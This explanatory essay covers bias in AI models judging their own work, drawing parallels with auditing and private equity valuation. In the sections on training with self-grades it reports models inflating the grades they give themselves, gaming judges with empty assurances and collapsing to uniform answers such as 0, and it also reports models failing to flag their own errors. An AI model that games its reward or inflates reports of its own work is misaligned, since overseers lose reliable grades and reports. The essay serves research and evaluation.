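In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that labels alone can affect a model's ratings. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-written sentences. The models did not write the sentences, so their selections had no recognisable style. The models then rated selections from one to seven for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each selection was labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false.

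The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label. Its true source had no significant effect on the score. All ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six models gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label.

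The effects are similar in size, though this result seems to contradict the finding that stated authorship hardly matters. A shift of 0.43 is about 7 percent of the range of a one-to-seven scale, and half a point is 5 percent of the range of a zero-to-ten scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.20 on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues could reasonably call a shift of that size negligible compared with the effect of placing work in the model's own turn. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings in the main experiment, enough to show that a small effect was real.

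The tasks probably matter too. Insecure code has a definite flaw, while a set of story ingredients is more open to interpretation, so a label can influence the score more. The label may also be more believable when the work has no style to contradict it. In the proposals, an "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered them for feasibility, so it didn't make the judges more lenient on every criterion. Neither team compared labels with positions in the conversation on both kinds of task, which would be the best test.

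When labels name real models, the models' reputations can also affect the judgement. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude choose the best of three blog posts on each of ten subjects. Gemini chose its own post about 45 percent of the time without labels but only 11 percent of the time with correct ones. Claude chose its own 47 percent of the time without labels and 60 percent with correct ones. The models tended to choose a post more often when it was labelled "Claude" and less often when it was labelled "Gemini", whichever model had written it. With only ten subjects the exact figures are unreliable, but a model clearly doesn't always favour work that carries its own name.

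### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also know that a statement is wrong and still fail to correct it in its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply, then let the model continue. The blind spot is the share of its success that the model loses when the error appears to be its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own apparent error)/(success after the user's error)

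If a model reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time after a user's error but 28 percent of the time after its own, its blind spot is the proportional drop in accuracy, 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open-weight models. The models could correct the same errors when a user made them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

Tsui traced much of the blind spot to training. The example answers used to train ordinary chat models are mostly polished, so they rarely show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89 percent. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. This doesn't conflict with Khullar's result on reasoning, because correcting a mistake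 partway through an answer is different from rating a finished one.

The 64.5 percent figure comes from planted errors, so it doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. The two conditions also differed in more than authorship, because the model began a new reply after a user's error but continued an existing one after its own. When Tsui put errors that models had really made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared.

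Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, explicitly asked models to check their reasoning. They planted a false claim in the model's reasoning and, in some runs, repeated it word for word in a message labeled as coming from the user, a tool or a stored memory. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out the error 53 percent of the time when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and 93 percent of the time when a user's message repeated it. Ten of twelve combinations of model and task improved significantly, by 23 to 93 percentage points, under whichever label worked best for that combination. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning barely helped.

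The improvement was mainly in pointing out errors. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the labels made little difference to final answers. But an unreported correction is of limited use to a supervisor who relies on the model to report errors.

Models are also less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again, usually after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, but seeing its earlier answer also made Gemma more confident, even though it gave Gemma no new information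 about the city.

### Managers who inherit an asset

People can show a similar attachment to their own decisions. In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw gave business students a company's research budget to allocate. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. After the chosen division did badly, every student had another $20 million to divide. Students who had made the original choice gave the failing division about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million.

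A board can replace a chief executive who bought a business, though it can't erase the executive's memory of buying it. Strong and Meyer found in 1987 that a change in senior management was the most important predictor of large write-downs. In 1997, Staw, Barsade and Koput reported that Californian banks tended to recognise more losses on bad loans when senior managers left. The new managers may have been more willing to admit that their predecessors had made poor loans.

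This evidence is hard to interpret because boards often dismiss a chief executive when the company is doing badly, which is also when its assets are likely to need writing down. Weisbach's 1995 study of acquisitions helps with this problem. It found that companies were more likely to sell a recently acquired business at a loss around the time the chief executive changed, even when the departing executive had reached retirement age. A sale price is also harder to manipulate than an internal estimate, because a buyer has to agree to it.

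The rival explanation is that new executives overstate losses, a version of the "big bath". Suppose the old chief executive valued a business at 100 million when it was worth 70 million. An honest successor would record a loss of 30 million. One who wanted to look good later could write the business down to 50 million, blame the 50 million loss on the predecessor, and then report a 20 million profit by selling it for 70 million. Pourciau found in 1993 that after unplanned departures, new executives tended to use accruals to lower profits in their first year and raise them in the next. Both explanations can be true of the same company, so a successor's lower value isn't necessarily right.

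A new instance of a model can judge work too harshly even though it has no predecessor to blame and no bonus to gain next year. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

### The rule against self-review

The international ethics code for accountants recognises a "self-review threat", the risk that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or their colleagues' earlier judgments. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits an auditor from keeping the books of a listed company that it audits. The auditor generally can't value the company's assets either, because it would then have to check its own valuation. These prohibitions mean that auditors don't have to decide case by case whether they can be objective about their own work.

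The evidence that self-review leads to worse accounts is thinner than the rule might suggest. In 2004, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz studied companies that had to correct their accounts and found no clear link between the corrections and the fees these companies had paid their auditors for designing financial systems or doing internal audit work. But companies that buy such services may differ from those that don't, and many errors are never discovered.

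The rule applies to the whole firm, so an auditor can't get around it by assigning the review to a colleague who wasn't involved in the original valuation. Having the same model judge its output in a fresh conversation is rather like assigning the review to that colleague. The model has no earlier answer in its context to stay consistent with, but its training is the same.

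## What happens when a model is trained on its own grades?

When a model is trained with its own grades as the reward, a lenient grade misleads the person who reads it and also changes the model, including how it will answer and grade next time.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026) tested the simplest version of this setup in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each task had an outside measure of success. For summaries it was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary.

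The researchers trained each model in three ways. With an outside reward, the model answered and its reward was its score on an outside measure. With an ignored grade, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the outside score. With a rewarded grade, its reward was the grade it gave itself. The grading instructions were identical in the last two setups, so any extra inflation with a rewarded grade should come from using the grade as the reward.

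A short argument shows why paying for the grade is a problem. Let *h* be the most that honest work can earn per round on average, which is below 1 because the model sometimes makes mistakes. If the model awards itself full marks, it earns 1 however bad the answer is. The same option is open in every later round, so honest work now can't lead to anything better later. Counting all future rewards, Africa and Ting show that:

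value of full marks − value of honest work ≥ 1 − *h*

If honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest round earns the model at least 0.2 less than a round in which it gives itself full marks. A manager whose bonus depended entirely on a value that nobody checked would have the same incentive to inflate it. DeepSeek's proof-writing model did not have this incentive, because it earned credit for accurate grades rather than high ones. Even when high grades earn the most reward, a model learns to give them only if it sometimes does so during training, so that the reward can reinforce them. This is very likely when the grade is a single number.

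In the summarization task, when Llama's own grade was its reward, that reward rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score stagnated at about 0.05. Under the outside reward, its ROUGE score was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average outside score, was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and 0.55 when it did not.

The 0.55 figure probably exaggerates how overconfident the models were without an incentive. Two good one-sentence summaries of the same article may share few words, so a summary can deserve a high grade and still have a low ROUGE score. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence, because the same measure applies to both. Some of that difference came from worse summaries rather than higher grades. When models were rewarded for the grades they gave themselves, the reward did not depend directly on the quality of the summary.

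Inflation was much smaller where right and wrong were clearer. On film reviews it was about 0.20 when the grade was used as the reward, and on both film reviews and arithmetic it was around zero or negative when the grade wasn't used that way. Mistral still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so decent work doesn't guarantee accurate grading. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly.

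### Convincing a copy of itself

Developers can avoid this particular problem by having the model write an answer and then judge it in a separate step. Training rewards only the answer, so the model can't simply write down a higher grade. It has to write an answer that it will accept when judging, and a correct answer is one way to do that.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems in this way. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent, almost exactly as it did when the model was trained with the true answers.

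The researchers then continued training well past that point. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. They contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was supposed to measure.

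The model was finding weaknesses that its judges already had, rather than benefiting from a judge that had become more lenient during training. In shorter runs, a frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a judge that changed with the model, and two frozen judges from other developers also began to mislead it. Averaging the verdicts of four models, three of them from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because most of the judges accepted the same empty formulas.

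*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. The model could raise a judge's score by praising its own predictions, so the developers tied part of the reward to fixed rules that praise couldn't influence.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Some training methods don't ask the model to judge its answers. In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times, and training treats the most common answer as correct.

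Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The label is 12, so each answer of 12 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The usual training method compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.625, so each 12 scores +0.375 and each other answer scores −0.625. Training makes 12 more likely and the others less likely.

If the correct answer is 15, the model has become less likely to give it. With the true label, the average reward would have been 0.25, and each answer of 15 would have scored +0.75. If all eight answers agree, every reward equals the average, so the problem has no effect on training, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

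Voting improves on a single answer only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. A vote over eight answers will be right about 71 percent of the time if a coin toss settles ties. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, the vote will be right 29 percent of the time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what repeated voting does to a model's answers. They considered training that fully optimises the reward from one vote, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous version of the model. Each such round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor:

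new odds = old odds × *e*^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a 40 percent chance rises to 64 percent, then 83, then 93. Each real training step moves the probability only part of that distance, but it still approaches 100 percent as long as the answer keeps winning the vote, even if the answer is wrong, because the formula doesn't include correctness.

Other methods reward confidence, which researchers can calculate from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. One version uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 90 percent, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 35 percent and a fifty-token answer about 0.5 percent. He et al. found that this reward led to overly brief answers.

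Averaging confidence over the tokens removes the advantage of short answers, but a model can then raise its average by padding its answer with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained on two rewards of this kind did this. Training on majority voting deteriorated more slowly, perhaps because that reward depends only on the final answer and not on how predictable the wording is.

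### Early gains and collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote in one run and correct answers in another. At first the majority-vote run matched or beat the other on three sets of competition problems. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers varied four training settings across five methods that reward agreement or confidence, and nearly every combination eventually deteriorated. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

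They argue that the timing depends mainly on whether the model's confidence matched correctness at the start. Voting makes a model more certain of answers it already favours, which helps as long as those answers are mostly right. When they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22 it became more certain of its original answer.

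The researchers also measured how many training steps seven models took before fewer than 1 percent of the rewards were accurate. With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, this took 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers. This supports the argument only indirectly, since both results could reflect some other strength of the original model.

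A collapsed model can still work out correct solutions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority voting. By step 846, it was giving the same final answer to every problem. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's answers agreed.

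Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Training can lead to this without the model planning it. On a hard problem, eight attempts might produce six different wrong answers and two zeros. Zero then wins with two votes, so training makes it slightly more likely. The other wrong answers vary from problem to problem, but zero can win on many problems, and it wins more often as it becomes more common.

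In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting worked over long training only for a model specialised in mathematics. Every model they tried collapsed when it was rewarded for confidence.

Wrong majority votes seem to cause most of the damage. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that training remained stable if they left out the problems on which the majority was wrong. In ordinary voting runs, the labels became steadily less accurate before performance fell sharply, because training on bad labels makes the model worse and it then produces worse labels.

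Leaving out the wrong votes requires knowing the true answers, so Wang and colleagues also tried getting true answers for only 20 percent of the problems. They trained a small classifier to predict which votes were wrong and which of those would mislead training most. The method used true answers for the cases predicted to be most misleading, kept the votes that looked most reliable and discarded the rest. The table gives the average scores of Qwen3-8B-Base on six sets of mathematics problems.

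| Training labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 |
| Majority votes | 36.5 |
| True answers for a random 20% of problems, votes for the rest | 35.5 |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, reliable votes for some others | 43.6 |
| True answers throughout | 44.6 |

Wang and colleagues used true answers for a random fifth of the problems, which didn't help, but Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented collapse in their model by showing the judge the true answer on a random 1 percent. Their model had found a trick that worked on almost any problem, and even occasional exposure brings a heavy penalty for such a trick, especially with a logarithmic reward that falls without limit as the probability of "Yes" approaches zero. Wang and colleagues left the votes on the other 80 percent of problems untouched, so wrong votes there still earned full reward.

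Another possible remedy is to reward variety, so the model doesn't settle on one answer too early. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, proved that in a simple model of training on one problem, a strong enough push towards variety prevents collapse. But a push that treats all answers alike doesn't change which answer is most common, so it can't correct a wrong majority. In their test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was right, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt compared with voting alone. The bonus is therefore most useful when something else can pick out the right answer.

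### Why wrong votes can still help

If voting only makes a model give its most common answers more often, the early gains are hard to explain. He and colleagues found a clue when they trained a model on each of six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers. The model kept getting the training problems wrong but started getting two other problems right. In another experiment, a model improved on competition problems after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

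Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at many problems at once. Each training step combines the training signal from a batch of problems into a single update to the model's parameters. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

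Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses, in five models from the Qwen and Llama families. Even two updates based on true answers differ if they come from different problems, so such pairs served as the baseline. Their cosine, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for updates at right angles, ranged from 0.37 to 0.84 depending on the model. Majority-vote updates matched true-answer updates almost as well, with cosines of 0.36 to 0.83. After correcting for the differences between samples of problems, the researchers estimated a cosine of about 1 between majority-vote and true-answer updates for every model.

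The votes were often wrong. The first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. The combined majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

Whether this works depends on how the errors add up. Part of a majority-vote update points the same way as the true-answer update, and the remainder points sideways. The misdirection *R* is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the true-answer update:

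*R*² = *wk*² × [1 + (*wB* − 1)*a*] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*b*]

*B* is the number of problems in the batch, *w* is the share with wrong labels, and *k* is the typical length of one problem's error relative to that of one problem's true update. The alignment *a* measures how closely the errors on different problems point the same way, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The alignment *b* measures the same thing for the true updates.

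Take a batch of 256 problems with 30 percent wrong labels, errors as long as the true updates (*k* = 1) and a true-signal alignment of 0.02. The bottom of the fraction is 1 + 255 × 0.02, or 6.1. If the errors are unrelated, the top is 1. If their alignment is 0.045, the top is 1 + 75.8 × 0.045, or about 4.41. Then:

unrelated errors: *R*² = 0.3 × 1/6.1 ≈ 0.049, so *R* ≈ 0.22

shared errors: *R*² = 0.3 × 4.41/6.1 ≈ 0.217, so *R* ≈ 0.47

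If the forward part is unchanged, unrelated errors turn the update by about 12 degrees and shared errors turn it by about 25. Larger batches help with only one of these cases:

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number. The true updates share a direction, so their total eventually grows in proportion to the number of problems, faster than the total of the unrelated errors. Shared errors grow as fast as the true updates, so misdirection can't fall below *wk*√(*a*/*b*), however large the batch. In this example, that limit is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45.

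Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by corrupting true labels. When they reversed about 20 percent of the rewards at random, the corrected cosine with the true-answer update stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a common rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. With about 31 percent reversed by that rule, it was slightly negative. The errors under the rule had an alignment of 0.042 to 0.048, so the figure of 0.045 is realistic for badly biased labels. Majority votes produced errors about as unrelated as those from a random reward.

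Rahman and colleagues found something similar in full training runs. They replaced the true answer to some of the problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and in mathematics they learned wrong labels almost as quickly as right ones. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

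### How unrelated errors become shared

Majority votes can push a model in the right direction early in training without guaranteeing a good result later, so this finding and the evidence of collapse can both be true. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and analysed the first 20, while He and colleagues' most stable run took about 1,000 steps to collapse. Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote updates to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct pointed in the right direction before training, but the same model's performance declined when Rahman and colleagues trained it on mathematics with majority votes.

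Even the short runs showed early signs of trouble. After 20 steps, training on majority votes had raised single-answer accuracy about 90 percent as much as training on true answers. But it had raised the accuracy of the majority answer only about a quarter as much, from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, compared with a rise to 84.5 percent with true answers. So the model had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently.

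The errors at different steps were also slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03. Over nine steps, this makes the accumulated error only about 11 percent larger than it would be if the errors were unrelated. Extrapolating the same alignment to 1,000 steps would make the accumulated error more than five times as large as with unrelated errors. This can't explain collapse by itself, because the true signal was much more consistent from step to step and would accumulate faster.

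The collapse is easier to explain if the true signal also fades. Once all of a model's answers to a problem agree, that problem no longer affects training. Problems the model reliably gets right therefore drop out, leaving harder ones on which its answers still differ and the majority answer is more likely to be wrong. If one default answer then starts to become the majority answer on many problems, the errors are no longer unrelated. A larger batch can't fix the errors of a model that answers 0 to everything, because the model makes the same error on every problem.

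None of the researchers tracked the alignment of errors throughout a collapse, so this account remains a plausible inference. If it is right, the alignment should rise before accuracy falls, and measuring the alignment every hundred steps would be a good test.

Results for small sets of problems are harder to explain. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail when a model revisits the same problems until the labels' errors accumulate. But when He and colleagues trained a model on the same 32 problems for 600 steps, it did not collapse, whereas training on 512 problems led to collapse every time. They suggest that the model memorised its answers to the small set without otherwise changing much. The voting rule also helps explain the result, because the model's answers to the 32 problems quickly became almost unanimous. Unanimous answers produce no further updates, so the errors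 had little time to accumulate.

A model can also supply its own reward by checking its solutions instead of voting on them. In a study by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked their own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The checks became less accurate at around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the model's true performance kept improving. The model could recognise a correct solution even when it rarely found one, so the recovery didn't depend on its first guesses being right.

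### The same arithmetic in a portfolio

Valuation errors add up in the same way. Suppose a fund owns 100 buildings worth 10 million each, and its valuation of each one is typically wrong by 1 million in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total is √100 × 1 million, or 10 million. That is 1 percent of the fund's total value of 1 billion, although each building's valuation is typically off by about 10 percent.

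Suppose the fund also uses a discount rate that is slightly too low, which overstates the value of every building by 5 percent. This adds 50 million to the total, and the bias remains 5 percent whether the fund owns 100 buildings or 10,000.

Many real errors are partly shared, for example because the same valuer was too optimistic about one city. If *n* valuations have errors of typical size *s*, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then:

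typical error in the total = *s* × √(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ])

The expression in square brackets has the same form as those in the misdirection formula. With 100 buildings and a correlation of 0.045, the typical error in the total is about 23 million, compared with 10 million if the errors were unrelated. With 10,000 buildings, it would be about 2.1 percent of the fund's value instead of 0.1 percent.

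American insurers could make large errors on individual bonds and still be only slightly too high overall because many of the errors cancelled out. The German banks' errors about default risk tended to go in one direction, so combining thousands of loans didn't bring the total close to the truth. An auditor who knows only that 30 percent of a company's valuations are wrong can't tell whether the errors cancel. Even if they do, someone buying a single building from the fund doesn't benefit.

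Valuations can also develop a feedback loop like the one in training. If a valuer prices each building by comparing it with others they recently priced, one valuation that is too high raises the next. Initially unrelated errors can then spread through the whole portfolio.

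## Can a reader correct for the bias and still use the report?

A reader who knew that a fund had overstated the value of every building by 5 percent could divide the total by 1.05. Readers rarely know the exact figure, but they often know that the report's author had a reason to exaggerate, and they can mark the number down. This can work quite well for the reader even if it doesn't stop the exaggeration.

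### Inflation that everyone expects

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes managers who inflate their profits even though nobody is fooled. Suppose a company's true profit is 100 and managers usually add 10. Investors see 110, subtract 10 and value the company correctly. If one manager honestly reports 100, investors still subtract 10 and conclude that the profit was 90. So even a manager who would prefer to be honest has to add 10 for investors to arrive at the true profit.

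Managers would be better off if none of them inflated their reports and investors took every report at face value, but then each manager could gain by adding 10. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Economists call inflating reports in this way signal jamming.

The inflation in Stein's model comes from real sacrifices rather than accounting entries. A manager might cut customer service, which raises this year's profit and loses customers next year. Each extra dollar of profit now costs more later than the one before, and the manager stops when:

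next year's cost of the last dollar = (1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/*r*)

Here *r* is the discount rate, π is the share of the manager's stock he or she will soon sell, and α is how much an extra dollar of profit today raises investors' forecasts for every later year. If *r* and π are both 10 percent and α is 0.5, the manager will give up as much as 1.22 × 1.5, or about $1.83, next year to report one more dollar now, although giving up anything above $1.10 wastes the company's money.

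The amount that investors subtract doesn't appear in the formula. They subtract it whatever the manager does, so it doesn't change what the manager gains from the next dollar. That gain depends on how much managers care about the current share price and how much investors learn from current profits. Stein suggests that start-ups face less of this pressure, because their current profits reveal little about a product that doesn't exist yet.

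### Inflation of unknown size

In Stein's model, investors can undo the inflation because they know how much managers care about the share price. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, investors don't know this, and the bias they can't undo makes the report less informative, as Nguyen (2015) explains in *Reporting Bias*.

Suppose half of all managers add nothing and the other half add 20. Subtracting 10 is right on average but wrong by 10 for every company. The part of the bias that investors can't predict has become noise, and they should rely less on the report. If bias and true profit are unrelated, the best weight to put on an extra dollar of reported profit is:

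weight = variance of true profit/(variance of true profit + variance of bias)

If true profits also typically differ from their average by 10, both variances are 100 and the weight is one half. If the average true profit is 100, the average report is 110. An honest manager who earned 120 and reports 120 gets credit for only 100 + 0.5 × (120 − 110), or 105.

This distrust at least makes inflation less rewarding. In the formula from Kronenberger and colleagues, the bias is proportional to the weight investors put on the report, so halving the weight halves the bias. But *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) points out that investors respond more to reports when they know more about managers' incentives, which gives managers more reason to inflate them.

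Some evidence supports the first half of that argument. In 2006, new American rules made companies disclose more about executives' pay. Share prices then responded more strongly to earnings at the affected companies than at others. Investors could be better off even if the average bias grew, because they can correct for an average bias but not for the noise around it.

### Private equity funds raising money

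Private equity funds are a good place to test these ideas. A fund buys companies or stakes in start-ups, holds them for years, then sells them. Its managers usually start raising money for their next fund before they have sold everything in the current one, so investors have to judge them partly on the managers' own valuations. Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013) describes early evidence that these valuations were generally cautious, but were inflated during fundraising and gradually came down afterwards.

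Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, found a different pattern from pure signal jamming, in which all managers would inflate and investors would mark them all down. They used cash flows and reported values for 2,071 buyout and venture funds, from more than 200 institutional investors that had committed about $750 billion, and a nearly complete record of which firms had raised new funds.

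An inflated value has to come down when the fund sells its companies for less. *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (NBER, 2016) therefore looked for returns that rose during a final push to attract investors and fell in the fund's last years. It found this pattern among managers who failed to raise another fund. Managers who raised one continued to beat the stock market afterwards, but by less than before.

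Managers who exaggerated their valuations were less likely to raise their next fund. Brown and colleagues also found that cautious valuations and returning cash to investors improved a manager's chances more than performance relative to the stock market did. The best funds seem to have understated their values. Their managers had a reputation to protect against later bad luck, whereas a struggling manager who might not survive without a new fund had less to lose by exaggerating.

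This suggests that investors investigated and avoided the managers who seemed to be exaggerating, rather than applying the same discount to everyone. The falling returns are not conclusive, though, because a firm that can't raise money may lose its best staff, which may make its remaining companies do badly.

Hüther (2023), in *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?*, offers another explanation for the peak. Earlier researchers had mostly used each fund's total value, but Hüther looked at 2,451 individual investments by 121 American buyout funds and found no sign of inflated valuations. The only investments that lost significant value after fundraising were those made shortly before it by funds with weak reputations.

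These funds were slow to invest the first 35 percent of their money and then invested the next 35 percent unusually fast. Raising a new fund is harder when the old one still has a lot of unspent money, so they seem to have rushed, paying about 35 percent too much for late purchases.

For example, suppose a fund owns one company that has grown in value to 200. Just before fundraising, it pays 135 for another that is worth only 100, and values it at the purchase price. The fund's reported value is 335 and later falls to 300. The total looks inflated even though the managers haven't raised the value of anything. An investor who marked down the whole fund by a tenth would get the total about right but undervalue the first company and overvalue the second.

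Whether a reader can correct for the bias isn't settled. In *Private Equity Valuation Management During Fundraising* (2022), Baik splits a fund's value into its companies' earnings and the multiples managers apply to those earnings. A company that earns 10 million is valued at 80 million with a multiple of eight and 90 million with a multiple of nine, so a manager can raise the valuation without any change in the business. Institutional Investor's *Here's More Evidence That Private Equity Managers Inflate Fund Values* presents Baik's results as evidence of manipulation. Baik advises investors to check both components and read the companies' own financial statements.

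Some investors may not want to correct the figures. Jackson, Ling and Naranjo (2023), in *Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity*, found that managers of property funds boosted and smoothed returns more when this had a larger effect on the returns their investors reported. Their evidence didn't fit the idea that investors were fooled by the manipulation or punished it. For instance, an employee who chose the fund for a pension scheme may be happy to report a flattering number to their boss.

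### The discount on Level 3 values

Share prices also show that investors discount doubtful values. Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) and Goh and colleagues (2015) found that investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets less than a dollar of Level 1 or Level 2 assets. The discount was smaller at companies with stronger governance.

Investors may discount Level 3 assets because they suspect deliberate inflation, or because the assets' value is uncertain. Robinson, Valencia and Smith (2018), in *Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value*, tried to separate these explanations using 266 American banks. They estimated the capital ratio each bank was aiming for, and assumed that banks close to their target had the most to gain from slightly higher values. Those banks reported larger gains on Level 3 assets, and investors discounted their Level 3 assets more.

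That is what one would expect if investors were using what they knew about each bank's motives. This interpretation is somewhat uncertain because banks don't publish their targets, and because Goh and colleagues had found no extra discount at banks that reported Level 3 gains. Robinson and colleagues also found that the apparent inflation shrank after new rules required fuller disclosure. A discount alone is a crude remedy, because a bank that has valued its assets honestly is also discounted when other banks' conduct makes investors suspicious.

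### Correcting a judge with gold labels

Investors mostly have to guess how biased a manager is. Someone who uses an AI judge can measure its errors by collecting gold labels for a small sample of outputs. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of a model's outputs, and the sample shows that it passes 95 percent of good outputs and 40 percent of bad ones. If *g* is the share of outputs that are good, then:

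0.95*g* + 0.40(1 − *g*) = 0.80

*g* = (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.73

So about 73 percent of the outputs are good. But the judge may be more lenient when the work is its own. If it passes 60 percent of its own bad outputs, the same pass rate gives a very different answer:

*g* = (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) ≈ 0.57

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges and point out that the raw pass rate can also be too low. If every output were good, the first judge would pass only 95 percent.

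An inaccurate judge also makes models look more alike than they are. If one model's outputs are 50 percent good and another's are 70 percent good, the first judge passes 67.5 percent and 78.5 percent of them, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11. The correction restores it by dividing by 0.55, the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad outputs. Statisticians call this difference Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate.

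### Honest error bars

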